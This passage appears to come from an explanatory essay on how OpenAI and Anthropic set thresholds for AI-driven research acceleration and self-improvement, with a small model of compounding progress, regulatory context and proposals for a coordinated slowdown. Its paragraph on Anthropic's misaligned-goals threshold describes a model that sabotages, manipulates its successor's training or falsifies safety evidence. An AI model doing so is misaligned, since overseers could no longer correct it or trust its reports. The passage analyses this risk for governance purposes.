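All three companies define their thresholds by what AI can do or how fast progress is, so a system that speeds up research counts whether or not anyone understands it. This fits the argument that a flawed AI could build its way to superintelligence. The criteria based on ability are more likely to miss such an AI, because one that makes frequent mistakes but tries a vast number of changes might never pass for a superhuman scientist or replace a whole research staff. The criteria based on speed would still catch it, though possibly late.

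A simple model gives a rough idea of how late. Suppose people alone produce one unit of progress per generation of models, and each unit leads to k more in the next. If k suddenly takes one of the values below and stays there, the pace changes as follows.

| k | Pace after 1 generation | After 4 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 2.05 | 5.5 | no limit |

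With k at 1.05, improvement already sustains itself, but the pace takes four generations to rise more than fivefold. If each generation takes three months, a company that waited for a fivefold speed-up would let the process run for a year, plus the several months that OpenAI requires the speed-up to last. A twofold threshold gives a much earlier warning. If k rose gradually, the pace would probably double before improvement became self-sustaining. The warning could still fail if other obstacles were slowing progress at the same time, because Anthropic compares the pace with past progress rather than with what would have happened without AI.

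Anthropic's policy used to include an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. The current version has no such threshold, though Anthropic suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible.

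The policy has a separate threshold for AI with the wrong goals, which doesn't depend on speed. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate how its successor is trained or the evidence that people use to judge its safety. This threshold addresses the danger of inherited goals more directly than any measure of acceleration does. Once it is reached, Anthropic itself commits mainly to describing the risk and how it monitors its models.

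The companies put their strictest thresholds near full automation because they expect existing oversight to fail there. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks, possibly including loss of control of the AI, could then appear faster than its staff can identify them. By the High threshold, OpenAI believes it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical threshold would require. Anthropic adds that faster AI research could very quickly bring on every other danger in its policy. It also found that lists of required controls written years ahead were too rigid. These are good reasons for strict measures at the late thresholds, but they don't show that weaker measures are enough before then.

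### Laws and proposals

Governments have left most of these definitions to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has developers define their own tiers of risk. Neither sets a speed of self-improvement at which development must stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

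Anthropic's policy recommends that independent bodies eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. If this happens through national laws, the policy recommends that countries harmonise their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them. In June 2026, the company also proposed that AI developers, including itself, prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

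Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. According to UA.News, Anthropic said in its filing of 2 November that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new leading models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

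A coordinated slowdown would need a measure of speed that competitors accept. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had changed over the years, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using it to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Developers can calculate it during the first stage of training, before they know what the finished model can do, which would shorten the delay in measuring progress. But companies would have to test on the same text to compare figures, and perplexity would miss improvements from later training, including much of what makes a model good at research.
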